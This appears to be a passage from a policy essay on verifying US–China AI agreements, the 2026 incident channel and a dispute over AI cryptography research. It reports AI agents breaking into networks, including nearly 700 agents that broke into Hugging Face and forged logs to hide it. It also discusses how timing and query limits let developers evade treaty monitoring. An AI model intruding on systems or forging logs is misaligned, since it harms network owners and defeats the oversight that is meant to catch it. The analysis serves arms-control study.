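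Daley does not claim that his treaty would suit every situation. Each country might value warning of the other's progress if both expected a small lead in AI to be temporary. But a leader that believed it could gain a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

The argument about why talks could stall is persuasive, but the cycle is not inevitable. Narrower checks made the 1987 missile treaty possible, partly because a sensor could identify the banned missile. A compute threshold is such a rough measure of an AI model's hacking ability that demands for more access would often be justified. For example, a legislator who objected that 1,000 undeclared chips could be used to produce a specialised hacking model would be describing a real gap.

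### How much monitoring can hide

Daley's response to the spying problem is filterability, meaning that a monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, because an inspector's promise to ignore unrelated secrets would not be enough.

Even a system that answered only yes or no could reveal much of what a state wants to hide. Suppose inspectors may ask whether the number of chips in one of the state's laboratories exceeds any figure they choose. If they know only that the number is below a million, ten well-chosen questions would narrow it to a range of about 1,000, because each answer halves the possibilities. The treaty would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

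A weekly answer to whether any run had passed the threshold would also reveal when a company was training its largest models. Answers every 90 days would hide most of this timing, but a developer who started a 29-day run just after one report would finish it two months before the next. Daley argues that a system gives no advance warning if it detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model. He therefore proposes that the hardware report during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious results.

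The evidence that monitoring can reveal only the agreed information comes from narrow tasks. Chemical inspectors already use instruments that report only matches with an agreed library, but these rely on recognisable chemical signatures, and hostile intent in a training run has no equivalent. For AI, Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. He considers the method useful but not proof that a whole treaty system could resist a determined state, which could combine the permitted answers with satellite images, job advertisements and intelligence from its spies. Harack and colleagues likewise expect their system only to approximate perfect privacy.

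Companies usually solve the problem by giving access to someone they trust instead. After the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR would have wide access to transcripts, and employees could share confidential information with it. This may produce a better account of what happened than any filtered system could, but Anthropic chose an investigator it trusted with its secrets, and the United States and China have no investigator that they both trust in this way.

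Daley proposes that governments, companies and independent scientists test possible monitoring systems together before anyone negotiates a treaty. They would measure what each system could detect, what information it leaked and how quickly it gave warning. Some results would stay secret to avoid helping cheats, but a jointly trusted panel would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. An international group of seismologists did similar work for the nuclear test ban. They developed and tested methods that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. That work took two decades, whereas the institute's ranges went from a weakly defended network to Zero Energy in about eight months.

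## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

The United States and China, which develop the most capable AI models, resumed official talks on the risks of AI in 2026 after a two-year gap. By December they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The texts they published do not limit either country's ability to attack computer networks or give either side a way to check what the other is doing.

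### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments had last held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Later in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

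MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese officials therefore knew that an American company had a powerful tool for finding software flaws but could not examine it.

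President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It gave no details of the agenda, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would write a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm the timetable.

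On 5 September, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two governments were preparing for talks in the middle of the month (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). One source said the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September, and the Chinese ministries that Reuters approached did not immediately reply.

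AI companies already search their own services for attacks, so the proposal might not have changed much inside either country. Each government would have had to trust the other's companies to report what they found. The companies also could not have reported on classified government use.

On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American export controls on chips and that China had not said whether it would accept.

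China accepted at the Washington summit later that week. The American text is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese government's nearly identical version. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November.

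Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

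### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described the alert channel as something the dialogue would create. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the channel has since opened or whether the dialogue met in November as planned.

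After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), cites no Chinese official and no written text.

This promise would be very hard to verify even if it were put in writing. An officer who spends one minute approving a list of 500 targets chosen by software is "involved", and a foreign observer could not tell that officer from one who had examined each target. The promise also might not cover breaking into a network in peacetime, because Bessent spoke of "major" military operations.

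### What an incident channel can do

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that line in June 1963, while still arguing about inspections under a test ban. It gave each leader a quick way to tell the other what was and wasn't happening, though it did not limit any weapons.

An AI channel could be useful for the same reason. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The danger is realistic. In July, according to The Jerusalem Post, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by forging logs.

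If agents like these entered the network of a Chinese power company, its engineers would see a skilled intruder working from American servers and deleting the evidence. American officials could use the channel to warn China that a company had lost control of the agents, and to send the server addresses to block. If the Chinese found the intruder first, they could use the channel to ask about it.

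China would still have to decide whether to believe the answer. A denial is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. If Chinese officials initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate, and expected an innocent government always to deny it and a guilty one to deny it 95 per cent of the time, a denial would lower their estimate only to about 49 per cent.

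A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion is much better evidence of innocence, because a deliberate attacker who sends one loses access to the network. If an innocent government would send such a warning half the time and a guilty one only 5 per cent of the time, the warning lowers the probability of a deliberate attack from 50 to 9 per cent. The channel would therefore be most useful if companies found their own accidents quickly and reported them to their governments. They may not manage this, since even Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one.

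The table compares what the channel could do in four situations with what states would need to verify a limit.

| Situation | What the channel allows | What a verified limit would need |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agent escapes during a test | A warning, with details that help the victim respond | Agreed rules for tests, and access to the company's logs |
| A hospital finds an intruder who seems to be working from the other country | A question, and perhaps an answer | A duty to answer, and a neutral body to examine the evidence |
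| Criminals attack both countries with a model they downloaded | An exchange of technical details | A rule on who may publish or supply such models |
| A government secretly trains a model for its own hackers | Nothing, because there has been no incident | Declarations, chip counts and signed records of training |

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking also included a hotline, which did not settle the later dispute over whether China had kept its promise.

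### The focus on non-state attackers

The two governments find it easiest to talk about criminals and terrorists. Bessent named them as the purpose of the talks in May, and Xiao also lists the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most urgent risks. A protocol to keep criminals from using a model like Mythos would not require either government to stop using such models itself, so the armed forces of both countries could continue to use AI to break into each other's networks.

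Even this narrow aim would burden China more than the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open source, which lets anyone download and modify them. A ban on publishing models with strong hacking capabilities would be fairly easy to verify, but it would restrict how Chinese companies spread their technology, while the leading American companies already keep their best models on their own computers. They therefore advise the United States not to use the talks to press China on open models, especially as the American government encourages its own companies to publish them.

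Freelancers and contractors who hack for governments also make it harder to distinguish state from non-state attackers. A rule that kept hacking models from criminals would have to specify whether these people could use them.

### What a leader and a follower would accept

*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports an interview in which Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China and doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules for AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

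On 14 May, the day that interview appeared, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that cooperation had to be reciprocal and that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. She suggested that the two countries exchange incident reports, model evaluation methods and techniques for attacking their own models to find weaknesses.

The two countries would not benefit equally from an equal exchange of information. A detailed American test of hacking ability could show Chinese developers which skills to train next, while a Chinese test designed for a less advanced model might teach American developers little. The country with the more advanced models therefore has reason to share less than it receives, which the other has reason to call unfair. Incident reports and methods for testing safeguards are easier to trade, because an accident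 with either country's models could damage the other's networks.

MacCarthy and Schonander try to avoid the bargaining problem. They want technical experts to meet regularly and explain how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, including cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Each side would adopt a safety measure only if it thought the measure worthwhile anyway, not in exchange for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander believe Biden and Xi did this with human control of nuclear weapons. Since neither side's commitments would depend on the other's, neither would need to verify compliance. The country ahead in AI and the country behind could both accept this, which makes it the most realistic of the proposals. But it can't stop either government from developing tools it wants, and both want tools for breaking into other countries' networks.

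Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, wants the two governments to create a crisis mechanism and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and several other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too ambitious for the next phase of the talks, but suggested that each side could promise to contact the other about urgent developments. The September agreement provides for this kind of contact but sets no red lines.

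Each government would probably prefer red lines that mainly restrict the other. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the output of a rival's better one, so a rule against stealing models would benefit the country with the better models. A rule against using AI to attack foreign networks would restrict both countries, but it would restrict the United States more as long as its models were better at such attacks.

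Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants the talks to aim for agreements that put some constraints on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also favours tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but would handle them separately from AI safety. A Chinese negotiator would have trouble separating the two, because both the export controls and the safety agreements would slow Chinese companies down. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in other countries.

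The wording of a limit on capability could decide which country benefits from it. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, and both governments promise not to train anything more capable than today's best American model. American companies would have to stop improving their models immediately, while Chinese companies could continue for six months and catch up. If each country instead promised not to exceed its own current best model, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Rules on behaviour, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, avoid this problem because both countries can obey them from the first day.

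James Lewis (2026) warns in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that China may enter negotiations to hamper American progress. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. The warning is fair, but it applies to both sides, since the United States, by Bessent's own account, wants to write the rules while it is ahead.

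Lewis argues that any agreement on AI would require participants to see the threat the same way and agree that governments must address it. It would also need few participants and the support of national leaders. The 2026 talks meet the last two conditions fairly well, since they involve only two countries and both presidents have endorsed them. The first two are more doubtful. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

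Lewis wrote in August that China seemed unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously. China agreed to the incident channel less than a month later, so he may have been too pessimistic about talks, though so far not about limits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the Washington summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement".

### The dispute over cryptography research

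In December, a dispute in the United States about cryptography raised the question of whether the leading country might restrain itself without asking for anything in return. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

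The request reportedly came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American systems. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article, based on unnamed sources, which said the agency asked the two companies to stop their research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Faisal also cites another account, which said OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. The NSA later disputed the reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

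The companies described a narrower kind of restraint. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in research, and they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

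For support, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in computing for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

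The companies' experience supports Goldwasser, since two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a few months. But both are American and have similar resources, and a follower might need longer. A delay could matter because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027. A pause that kept the results from being stolen until then would do some good, but it would also leave defenders knowing less about which systems to repair first. Restricting access to the findings reduces the risk of theft without this disadvantage, so it is easier to justify than halting the research.

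China could check very little of this. Chinese researchers could ask the companies' public models to attack a cipher and see whether they refused. They could also connect to American websites and see how many had adopted the newer standards. They would learn about American defences from these checks, but nothing about unreleased models. The mathematical work would look like any other computation in a data centre. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had even identified the affected standards.

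Watching for attacks would not help much either. An intruder who copies files from a company's network may leave traces there, but a government that has found a weakness in a cipher can record encrypted messages as they cross the internet and decode them on its own computers. The sender and recipient would have no sign that anyone had read them.

The reported arrangement could even look like preparation for an attack. If the companies stopped most of their research but kept a small team working with the NSA, American officials might see this as protecting the public from a dangerous discovery. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from the same facts that a code-breaking agency was taking control of a new method of breaking codes.

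VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Such secret restraint may protect Americans, but China cannot respond to it without knowing about it. If the companies did pause their work on breaking encryption, the pause gave China no reason to stop its own.
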